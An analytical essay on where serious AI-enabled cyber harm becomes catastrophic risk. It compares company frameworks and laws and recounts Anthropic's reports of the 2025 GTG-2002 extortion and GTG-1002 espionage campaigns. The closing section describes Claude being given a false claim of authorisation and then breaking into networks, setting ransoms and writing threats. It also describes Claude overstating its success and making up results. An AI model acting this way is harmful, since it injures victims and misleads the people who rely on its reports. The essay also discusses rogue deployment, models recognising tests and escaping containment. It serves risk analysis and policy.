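# Where Serious Cyber Harm from AI Ends and Catastrophic Danger Begins

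## The claim that current models are not catastrophically dangerous

Frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, can write software, find mistakes in it and run other programs. People need much the same skills to break into computer systems. Since August 2025, AI companies have reported that attackers used such models to spy on organisations and extort money from them. Yet many of the researchers and executives who worry most about AI still expected the greatest danger to come from future systems much more capable than those the attackers used.

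The moderate view holds that AI risk is serious but tractable, that current models are not catastrophically dangerous, and that the great danger comes with systems near or above human level. People who hold this view have meant several different things by "not catastrophically dangerous", and whether the attacks contradict the view depends on which meaning is used.

Espionage means breaking into a system to copy information, often for a state and preferably without the owner noticing. Extortion means demanding money under threat of publishing stolen files or leaving the victim's systems locked. Both often begin with an exploit, a working way of using a software flaw to gain access or control. Software makers close flaws with patches, but a zero-day is a flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Critical infrastructure means systems whose failure endangers life or the economy,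 such as power, water, hospitals and payments. The choice of victim can matter more than the attacker's skill. A crude attack that locks a hospital's records may endanger patients, while even a very skilled theft of a ministry's email doesn't stop anything from working.

### What Cotra and Amodei said

Ajeya Cotra has worked on AI risk since 2018, for years at the funder Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and more recently at METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities. She set out her view in a long interview with 80,000 Hours, *Ajeya Cotra on whether it’s crazy that every AI company’s safety plan* (80000_Hours, 2026), recorded on 20 October 2025 and published the following February.

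Her argument depends on what she calls crunch time, a short period she expects in which AI automates most AI research and the largest risks are decided. She reasoned that once AI does nearly all the research at a leading company, ten or more years of progress might take one or two years, or even six months. At the start of crunch time, "AIs might not be that dangerous", but the default path from there might lead in about 12 months to a superintelligence that nobody could control. If the models at the start of crunch time might not be very dangerous, the weaker models of October 2025 presumably were not either.

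She came closest to judging existing models when she discussed benchmarks, the standard tests of what a model can do. A perfect score on all of them would not have convinced her that a model was a threat to the world. Her view was partly about the tests, which were not demanding enough to settle the matter.

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that AI-led cyberattacks had already happened, some of them at large scale and for state espionage. He expected them to become "a serious and unprecedented threat" to computer systems around the world. But he gave them only one paragraph, in a chapter mostly about biological weapons, for two reasons. He thought cyberattacks were much less likely to kill people, and certainly not on the scale of biological attacks. He also thought defence had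 better prospects against them. A pathogen spreads on its own while the response has to organise detection and vaccination for whole populations, but he saw at least some hope that cyber defenders could keep up if they invested properly.

Both are reasons to rank cyber below biology, but neither rules out a catastrophic cyberattack. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei described one that might be catastrophic, an attack on the satellites that detect nuclear launches. He attributed that ability to "powerful AI", his term for something like a country of geniuses in a datacenter. In a later essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he still put such systems a year or two away, though by then he saw "very real risks" to cybersecurity in existing models.

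### Three readings of the claim

Cotra was talking mainly about AI systems that might take over, and Amodei about people who misuse them. The claim that current models are not catastrophically dangerous can mean at least three things:

1. The historical reading: no model has yet caused a catastrophe.
2. The autonomy reading: no model would or could cause one by acting on its own.
3. The uplift reading: no model gives people enough uplift to cause one. Uplift is the extra ability that an attacker gains from AI over what he could do without it.

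Suppose a developer tests a new model, finds that an amateur could use it to stop card payments across a whole country for months, and decides not to release it. If months without card payments count as a catastrophe, the uplift reading is now false. The historical reading is still true because no payments have been stopped, and the autonomy reading is still true because the model did only what the testers asked.

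Suppose a different model, given a harmless exercise, leaves its test network and enters a stranger's computer without anyone telling it to. That would be evidence against the claim if the claim is about what models do on their own, though breaking into one computer is far from a catastrophe. It would not show what an amateur could do with the publicly sold version, which may refuse to help.

If the historical reading is false, one of the other readings is false too, because a model that caused a catastrophe must have either acted on its own or been used by someone. But the historical reading could be true even if a model is fully capable of catastrophe today, because nobody with access may have tried to cause one. A clean record is therefore fairly weak support for the moderate view.

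### Harm, capability and risk

People who argue about these readings often confuse harm, capability and risk. Harm is what people have already suffered, such as lost money, stolen data or deaths. Capability is what a model can do, whether or not anyone has used it that way. Risk combines the likelihood of each possible future harm with its size.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, gives a standard way to put a number on this, called expected damages: multiply the probability of each potential harm by its size, then add up the results. With *p* for probability and *h* for the size of the harm:

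expected damages = *p*₁*h*₁ + *p*₂*h*₂ + *p*₃*h*₃ + …

In a hypothetical example, extortion is certain to cost $1 billion every year, and an attack that would cost $1 trillion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year. Both have expected damages of $1 billion a year. After a century, the extortion would have caused damage every year, but there would be about a 90% chance that the trillion-dollar attack had never happened. Anyone who judged only by harm already done would probably miss half of the expected damages.

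The size of *h* also determines what counts as a catastrophe. Anthropic reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and addresses the numerical definitions in laws separately. Under Anthropic's usage, even a long run of billion-dollar extortion cases would not qualify unless together they destabilised global systems.

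A model may also be able to do great damage and still pose little risk if its safeguards (refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits) hold, or if nobody who wants the damage can use it. Writing about biology, Amodei argued that most people able to release a plague are disciplined specialists with careers to lose, while most who might want to release one lack both discipline and skill. AI could change this by giving anyone the skill. He acknowledged that many would-be attackers might lack the patience even with a model's help, but called this "very flimsy protection".

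Anthropic's measurements as of mid-2025 suggested that models gave substantial uplift in several areas relevant to biological weapons, perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success. Amodei thought that models without safeguards were probably close to being able to guide someone with a science degree, but no training in biology, through the whole process of making such a weapon. So for biology, the uplift reading that he could have defended in January 2026 depended partly on Anthropic's filters. It applies poorly to open-weight models, because anyone can download them and remove their safeguards.

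### What the published risk reports rated

Several formal assessments appeared between October 2025 and November 2026, and most concern the autonomy reading. The earliest, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), covers the models that Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, around the time of the first reported campaigns. It assesses how likely it was that a model, acting on its own and against its developers' intentions, would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe.

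METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the internal agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. These agents are models that use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps with little human direction. METR asked whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into means, motive and opportunity, which separates whether the agents could do this, the question in the autonomy reading, from whether they would.

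Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that by August Anthropic had raised its rating for misalignment, in which a model pursues aims that its developers did not intend, and had cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists among its limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes. If a model behaves well because it has noticed a test, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave an outside opinion on one part of the August report.

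| Date | Assessor | Threat | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Bowman and colleagues | Misaligned action that contributes to later catastrophe | Very low, not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Sabotage by models | Very low, not negligible |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Automated research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low, not negligible |
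| February 2026 | Anthropic | Novel chemical and biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| February–March 2026 | METR | Rogue deployment inside AI companies | Small ones plausible, highly robust ones out of reach |
| August 2026 | Anthropic, via Axios | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low, raised from very low |
| November 2026 | METR | Automated research, models of 15 July | Low, but an early warning threshold plausibly crossed |

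None of these rows rates the risk that people will use a model for cyberattacks. Anthropic's February criteria may be why. The company looks for threats that combine large potential damage with high likelihood, and it gives lower priority to kinds of attack that have been rare or less damaging in the past, unless there is specific reason to expect AI to change the pattern. The August report again left cyber out of its core threats. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August report, Mowshowitz found this odd. He understood the argument that cyber is not catastrophic enough on its own, but thought that in practice the report had to deal with it. Because the "low" ratings in these reports apply to other threats, they don't show that AI-assisted hacking poses little catastrophic risk.

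The assessors' independence also had limits. METR let companies leave its spring exercise silently, and it held back some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto its publication, although they say they changed no conclusions. I would not dismiss the verdicts for these reasons, but they are weaker evidence than a fully independent inspection would provide.

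The rating for automated research also matters to the moderate view because it bears on how close crunch time is. Cotra expected AI that beats the best human experts at any computer-based task in the early 2030s. In November 2026 METR published a separate study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the study found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with most of the speed-up probably due to AI. He thought a naive extrapolation put full self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people, less than a year away.

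That is his extrapolation, and METR stressed that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted most of what METR found most informative. Still, a doubling is hard to reconcile with a relaxed timetable. The moderate view describes the models of a particular date, so it becomes outdated sooner when research moves faster.

### Whether danger requires general ability

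The moderate view ties the greatest danger to systems near or above human level. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* disputes the assumption that catastrophe requires general intelligence. It accepts that loss of control may require general ability, but argues that a malicious expert trying to create a new pathogen needs only a model that is strong in biology, and that damaging cyberattacks at scale don't require general intelligence either. AI progress has been uneven, with models far better than people in some areas and well below them in others. If that continues, the first society-wide danger should come from a system that is superhuman in one dangerous skill and mediocre in the rest.

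I find this persuasive as a point about where to look. It applies mostly to the uplift reading, because a person using a narrow tool can supply the plans. It also weakens the moderate view as people often summarise it, because being "not yet at human level" overall doesn't make a model safe if it has already passed that level in the one skill that matters. Amodei concedes much of this in his remarks on biology, where he worried about models well short of his country of geniuses.

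For cyber, though, the argument doesn't establish that damaging attacks would be catastrophic, and the moderate reply relies on that distinction. Amodei argues that cyberattacks kill few people and that defenders can compete. More concretely, Cotra expected very powerful AI to uncover a great many new flaws in critical systems, including the power grid and weapons. She proposed using the same models, which are as useful to defenders as to attackers, to find and patch those flaws first.

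The reply depends on whether defenders or attackers get the necessary capabilities first, and on whether anyone does the patching. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Cotra, suggested that a specialised model that can design dangerous viruses might arrive before any model that understands medicine and society well enough to devise countermeasures. Cotra agreed. She said that AI doing defensive work was a prediction to plan around and "not a guarantee". She also thought companies might fail to move enough of their AI labour from building stronger models to protective work, because they would be under pressure from competitors at that moment.

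## Where company frameworks and laws draw the line

To judge whether a model is catastrophically dangerous in cyber, people first have to agree how bad an attack or how capable a model must be to count. AI companies have tried to settle this in safety frameworks, which state in advance which abilities would call for extra protection or a halt. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published a framework. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act.

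### Outcome thresholds and capability thresholds

An outcome threshold is set at an amount of harm, measured for example in deaths or monetary damage. A rule about attacks that kill more than 50 people uses this kind of threshold. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as break into a well-defended network unaided.

Companies usually start with a possible harm and work back to the AI capabilities that could cause it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large AI developers, describes this process in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). Developers first identify the worst plausible outcomes, such as a destructive attack on critical infrastructure. They can do this by studying past disasters such as the Morris worm of 1988 and NotPetya in 2017, both malicious programs that spread from computer to computer. They also list the tools,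 skills and resources a successful attack needs, for attackers ranging from novices to the most capable hacking groups. They can then test whether a model supplies what a given attacker lacks.

If a company's only promise was to withdraw a model once it had contributed to $1 billion of damage, it would learn that the model was too dangerous from the attack itself, and probably some weeks late, after investigators had worked out what the attackers used. If the model were open-weight, the company could not recall the copies that others had downloaded. OpenAI accepts in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that new kinds of severe risk may need significant safeguards against "harms that have never been realized".

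Waiting for evidence of harm is sometimes reasonable, though. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that framework, treats cyber misuse as relatively low-stakes when a company runs the model on its own servers, because small-scale misuse would probably happen first, somebody would notice, and the company could withdraw the model. That reasoning seems sound for extortion, where many attackers try similar things and some get caught. It applies less well to a state that saves its best exploit for a single attack, and it doesn't help if a model does damage while its developer is still testing it.

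Capability thresholds have their own weakness, because tests only approximate what a model can do in the world. OpenAI treats a test result as a lower bound, since users may later find ways to get more out of the same model. But a high score can also overstate what a model can do. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for complying with AI laws, explains that some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them doesn't prove it has. OpenAI has therefore sometimes treated a model as having reached a threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a sensible policy for a company, but it means that a model can be classified this way when nobody has shown that it has the ability in question.

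### What OpenAI counts as severe harm

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) covers risks of "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI deliberately set the bar high so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and it deals with smaller harms by other means.

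OpenAI uses the figure to help decide which abilities to track. An ability must be measurable and have a plausible route to severe harm. The harm must be immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be "net new", meaning that people using the tools of about 2021 could not have caused it at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker. An old type of attack can meet this last condition if AI puts it within reach of much less skilled people, so the condition is close to the uplift reading. Cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself qualified, but persuasion did not.

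In the same document, OpenAI stated that even its most advanced models, without any safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology or cybersecurity. This is the uplift version of the moderate view, with a very high bar for what counts as severe. OpenAI expected its assessment to change soon, describing itself as "on the cusp" of systems that could create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

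### The High level

OpenAI sets two levels for each category. High means a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm through existing routes. Critical means it presents a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches High in cyber if it removes bottlenecks that now limit how many attacks people can carry out. It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real operations. A hardened target is a system whose weaknesses were removed before an attack, for example by installing patches and restricting who can log in.

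The worry at this level is the number of attacks. A gang with three skilled members can attack only a few companies at a time, but a model that did their work might let the gang attack hundreds, with no single attack worse than before. OpenAI also worried that a model that could hack and act alone for long periods might get past the sealed environments and monitoring used to contain it. The company could then lose its ability to track any other risk.

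One critic of OpenAI's framework called its High threshold vague and objected to the word "automating", because AI might make human hackers far more effective well before it automated their work. The objection is fair, but the threshold may be broad enough to cover that case. It applies to models that remove bottlenecks, "including by" automating work, so a model that made each hacker ten times as productive could arguably qualify even if people still directed every step.

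By December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' scores on one type of hacking exercise had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. At that pace, a company that waited until it was certain a model had reached High could easily respond only after releasing it.

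### The Critical level, clause by clause

A model can reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is that it can, without human intervention, use tools to find zero-day software flaws and turn them into functional exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems".

Almost every word of OpenAI's clause narrows it. Security specialists grade flaws by how much damage they allow, and a model that found only minor ones would not qualify. A functional exploit is one that works, which excludes a flaw that seems dangerous in theory but that nobody can use. "Many" means that one success is not enough, however impressive, though OpenAI gives no number. "Real-world" seems to exclude success limited to practice targets. "Critical systems" presumably includes power grids and payment networks, and perhaps also the operating systems and browsers that almost everyone relies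 on, but OpenAI doesn't list them. The model also has to do all this without human help.

The second way is for the model to devise and carry out novel attack strategies from start to finish, against hardened targets, given only a high-level goal. This clause doesn't mention zero-days, critical systems or "many". Suppose testers tell a model to obtain the designs for a company's next product, and it invents a new way in and steals them. That model might meet the clause even if it couldn't harm a power station.

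OpenAI says it set the Critical level because a lone actor with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own systems. The attacker would still have to turn access into physical or economic damage, and neither clause requires evidence that the model can do this. A model could therefore reach Critical without being able to cause thousands of deaths. Capability thresholds are meant to mark abilities that could lead to such harm, and OpenAI thinks this ability could.

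OpenAI has also described the line more loosely. When it placed its model Astra at Critical in September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explained that such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many "well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. This description leaves out the severity levels and the word "critical". "Without a person guiding each step" also sounds easier to meet than "without human intervention", because someone who picks the target and approves the last move hasn't guided each step. This public summary may not reflect how OpenAI applied the test, but anyone who read only the announcement would think the threshold was lower.

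### What each level obliges OpenAI to do

OpenAI can still release a model rated High, but it must protect the model against theft. It must also have strong safeguards against misuse before offering the model to outsiders, and safeguards against misaligned behaviour before using it widely inside the company. OpenAI also commits to helping improve cyber defence.

At the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. This is the strongest duty in the framework, but OpenAI writes the standard and so largely controls when the halt ends. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

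In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra and was pausing only the work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) makes clear that work meeting those controls could continue.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), so the clauses above may be changed or removed. The 2025 version also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, but only if overall risk doesn't meaningfully increase. OpenAI must also announce the change and remain more protective than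 the rival.

### Anthropic has no voluntary cyber threshold

Anthropic takes a different approach in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July. It sets four capability thresholds:

- help for people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapon
- help for a well-funded team to make novel ones
- misaligned AI in high-stakes settings
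- AI that automates or dramatically speeds up research in fields that affect international security

None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy is about cyberattacks, so in principle a model could become the best hacker in the world without crossing any of them. Hacking could matter indirectly, since it could help an AI system sabotage its developer, and the research threshold mentions weapons development as a field. But Anthropic's tests for that threshold focus on AI research.

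Anthropic's *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes Claude Mythos Preview as the company's most capable frontier model to date. Anthropic chose not to make it generally available, but stated that the decision did not stem from the requirements of its scaling policy. A commenter on the post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier* suggested that either the policy had failed to gate a dangerous model, or the danger was a specific one that the policy was never meant to cover. The second reading seems closer to the text, since the policy had no cyber threshold for the model to cross. It also means that the policy left Anthropic free to decide otherwise.

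Anthropic has also loosened the policy's commitments. According to GovAI, the original 2023 version committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer commits to following the recommendations on its own. It promises to delay development only in certain situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a model that crosses the research threshold, though it would "strongly consider" pausing in others.

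Anthropic published a separate *Frontier Compliance Framework*, which California's law requires. It rates models in tiers on cyber offence, as well as on weapons, sabotage and loss of control. The document that sets out what Anthropic considers best practice has no cyber tiers.

### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google DeepMind set a cyber threshold in version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, published in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm at a severe scale. This definition is closer to expected damages than OpenAI's clauses are, because a model could qualify by making many attacks slightly more likely. But the company doesn't quantify "severe", and the definition doesn't mention zero-days or infrastructure. Before general release of such a model, Google DeepMind has to make a case that its safeguards have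 reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025, which OpenAI credits as an influence on its own criteria, Meta described scenarios it wanted to prevent and asked how much a model would help bring them about. One was a fully automated break-in to a company-sized network that followed best security practice. Another was the automated discovery and reliable use of critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software before defenders could patch them. A third was widespread economic damage from scams. Meta would not release a model that gave significant uplift towards a scenario. If a model would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta could not reduce the risk, it would stop development.

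Meta called these outcomes catastrophic, yet the break-in scenario involves only one well-protected company. A theft from such a company might cost millions of dollars or cause no measurable loss. OpenAI defines severe harm as starting at hundreds of billions of dollars. People at the two companies could therefore agree on the facts of an attack but disagree about whether it was the kind their frameworks are meant to prevent.

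### California, New York and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss, in a single incident. Only certain kinds of incident count, including a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. The definition does not mention zero-days or critical infrastructure.

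The limit on human oversight matters a great deal for attacks like those of 2025. Suppose a gang uses a model to find victims and write malware, but people approve each step, and the attack causes $2 billion in damage. That exceeds the damage threshold, but the attack may fall outside the cyber clause because people were supervising. In effect, California wrote the autonomy reading into its definition of a catastrophic cyberattack, whereas for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, expert-level help to a person is enough.

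The law mostly requires openness. Companies must publish a framework and, before deploying powerful new models, a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risk. They must protect whistleblowers and face fines if they break their published commitments. According to Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, they must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. None of these duties prohibits a company from releasing a model it considers catastrophically risky.

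The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 set the line at 100 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the act close to California's definition, including its figure of 50 people, but kept a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, which is shorter than California's. The act takes effect in January 2027.

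The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, contains no casualty figure. It lists cyber offence as one of four main risks. OpenAI's legal framework, which follows the Code's wording closely, describes this risk as "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems". A model can create this risk by lowering the barriers for attackers or by increasing the damage they can do, for instance by automatically finding flaws and generating exploits. The Code therefore covers the human-directed attacks that California's cyber clause may miss. Companies that sign must sort models into tiers, estimate when they will reach the higher tiers, and decide whether each risk is acceptable. METR (2025) included the duty to make these estimates in an example framework drawn mainly from the Code. If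 a model is involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company must make a first report within two days.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* combines the American and European approaches. It sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and defines three cyber tiers. Tier 3 is worded almost identically to the Critical level of the *Preparedness Framework*, but it imposes a milder duty. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the risk remaining after safeguards is too high, but the tier does not require it to halt development.

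| Source | Type of line | Wording on infrastructure | Wording on novel exploits | Figure | Duty triggered |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, High | Capability | None; "reasonably hardened targets" | Automated discovery and use of relevant flaws | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Capability | "Critical systems", in one of two clauses | Zero-days of all severities, or novel strategies | As for High | Halt development until a standard exists |
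| OpenAI, legal Tier 3 | Capability | As for Critical | As for Critical | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion | No deployment if remaining risk is too high |
| Anthropic, voluntary policy | Capability, but none for cyber | None | None | None for cyber | None for cyber |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | Capability | None | None | "Severe", without a number | Case for safety before release |
| Meta, 2025 | Outcome scenarios | None; a well-protected company network | Critical zero-days in popular software | None | No release, or a stop to development |
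| California, SB 53 | Outcome | None | None | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion | Published framework; incident reports in 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Outcome | None | None | Close to California's | Similar; incident reports in 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Described risk, with tiers set by companies | "Critical systems" | Automated discovery of flaws and exploit generation | None | Assess and reduce risk; report incidents |

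### How far apart the figures are

If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is at least 200 times California's threshold for property damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, its casualty threshold is at least 40 times California's. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons is higher still, referring to consequences comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. The pandemic caused more than seven million reported deaths, about 140,000 times California's casualty threshold.

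Part of the gap makes sense because the figures trigger different duties. A company that crosses California's low threshold must disclose and plan, while OpenAI's much higher threshold supports a commitment to stop development. It is reasonable to ask for disclosure and planning at a lower level of danger than a halt.

A threshold written for one legal duty can cause trouble when it is reused for another. In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft of a federal bill written by Anthropic. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that the bill would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses almost exactly the same numbers to trigger transparency duties, whereas the draft made them a condition for blocking a model at all. Stanciuc's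 *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the bill after AI safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

Per-incident thresholds also fit poorly with expected damages. Suppose one model is certain to enable ten separate attacks a year, each costing $900 million. Its expected damages are $9 billion a year, but no single incident reaches California's threshold. Another model has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of enabling one attack that costs $500 billion. Its expected damages are $500 million a year, one-eighteenth as much, but only this second model could enable harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. Much of the argument over AI-assisted extortion is about models of the first sort, which can do a lot of damage without producing the single large event that most of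 these definitions require.

### Words that leave room for judgement

OpenAI's levels depend heavily on the word "hardened." Targets are "reasonably hardened" at High and "hardened" at Critical, but the clauses don't define the difference. A hospital that installs patches every month is harder to attack than most targets but much easier than a central bank. The same successful break-in could support either rating, depending on which of the two a tester has in mind as "hardened."

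The term "novel" is also unclear. Most attacks combine known methods, and if a model combined them in a new order, the attack might count as novel or as merely competent. OpenAI's legal framework makes this harder because it lists "technical novelty" in finding and using flaws among its examples for Tier 2, while novel strategies define Tier 3. Testers therefore have to judge how novel an attack is.

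The vaguest terms in these frameworks and laws describe how much a model must help. OpenAI's biology threshold depends on whether a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" compared with the tools of 2021, which sets a baseline. The test in California's law is whether a model will "materially contribute" to the harm. Few people would call a model's contribution material if attackers used it only to translate their ransom notes, but most would if it chose the victims and wrote the malicious code. Many real cases are likely to fall in between, and the answer may depend on whether the attackers could have managed without the model, which investigators can rarely establish. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expect California's choices in applying the law to affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad.

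For now, the companies make most of these judgements themselves, and they can err in either direction. OpenAI treats a model as having crossed a threshold when it can't rule that out, but a less cautious company could interpret the same wording as requiring proof. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold, so OpenAI could rate a model Critical while Anthropic reports no crossing for a model that is equally good at hacking.

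## The extortion and espionage campaigns of 2025

Anthropic reported two of the best-known AI-assisted attacks of 2025. Its threat intelligence team looks for people who misuse the Claude models, bans their accounts and publishes some of what it finds. The team gives each attacker or group a number with the prefix GTG, short for "generative threat group". GTG-2002 was an extortionist, and GTG-1002 was a group of spies. Both used Anthropic's coding agent, a version of Claude that can write and run programs.

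### GTG-2002: one extortionist, potentially 17 victims

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal who copied organisations' private files and threatened to publish them unless the owners paid. The targets included health care providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. Anthropic wrote that the operation had "potentially" affected at least 17 organisations in a month, but the Japan Times omitted "potentially" when it reported the figure. According to Gizmodo, the whole operation lasted more than three months, and Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said the attacker appeared to be one person outside the United States.

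The stolen files included patient records, social security numbers and bank details, and at least one victim was a defence contractor. Demands ran from about $75,000 to over $500,000. It is still unclear how many victims paid, or how much. The hacker relied only on the threat of publication and, unlike many extortionists, did not lock anyone's systems. A clinic could therefore keep treating patients, even though the hacker had their records.

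The hacker gave Claude standing instructions with preferred methods, a way of ranking targets and a false claim that the work was authorised. Within those instructions, Claude made many of the choices, including how to get into particular networks and which data to copy. After a theft, it studied the victim's finances to suggest a ransom, then wrote a threat based on what that victim had most reason to fear, such as a regulator's penalties. It also suggested other ways to profit from the data.

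Anthropic concluded that one person could now have the impact of a criminal team. The case is weaker evidence that AI can turn a novice into a hacker, because someone who can write detailed methods for a model to follow probably already knows how to hack.

Anthropic's account of who was in charge also shifted. In August it stressed that AI was making both strategic and tactical decisions. In November, comparing this case with the espionage case, it wrote that humans had been "very much still in the loop, directing the operations". Both descriptions can be true, since a person can direct an operation while a model makes most of the choices within it. But readers of the August account alone would probably have imagined less human control.

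### GTG-1002: about 30 targets and a handful of breaches

The second case was discovered in mid-September 2025. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published in November, a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against roughly 30 targets in several countries: large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

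Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful break-ins but has not published an exact number. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote of "several" in its letter asking Amodei to testify. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, testified in his place and told Congress that most of the attempts had failed (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). If "a handful" means five, the group got into about one target in six. Anthropic said the organizations breached included major technology corporations and government agencies, but named none of them.

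People chose the targets. Claude then examined each target's systems, looked for weaknesses and tested them, largely without help. Once inside, it searched for valuable data and sorted what it found by its worth to an intelligence service. The operators kept three kinds of decision for themselves:

- whether to go from examining a target to breaking in
- whether to use stolen logins to get further into the network
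- which data to take and keep

Anthropic estimated in a blog post that people stepped in at perhaps four to six critical points in each hacking campaign.

Claude often overstated its success and sometimes made up results. It reported logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. The operators had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. It is hard to tell how much this checking slowed the group down. Anyone can quickly test a login, but it may take an expert to recognise that a supposedly secret document is worthless.

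Anthropic attributed the campaign to China with "high confidence". Graham said the attackers hid their traffic behind a sophisticated network, had targets that matched known Chinese interests, and kept Chinese working hours, with breaks for lunch and national holidays. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Klein added that the attackers' infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese groups, but said he could not disclose all the evidence. Working hours are easy to fake. The technical overlaps are probably better evidence, but Anthropic has not published them.

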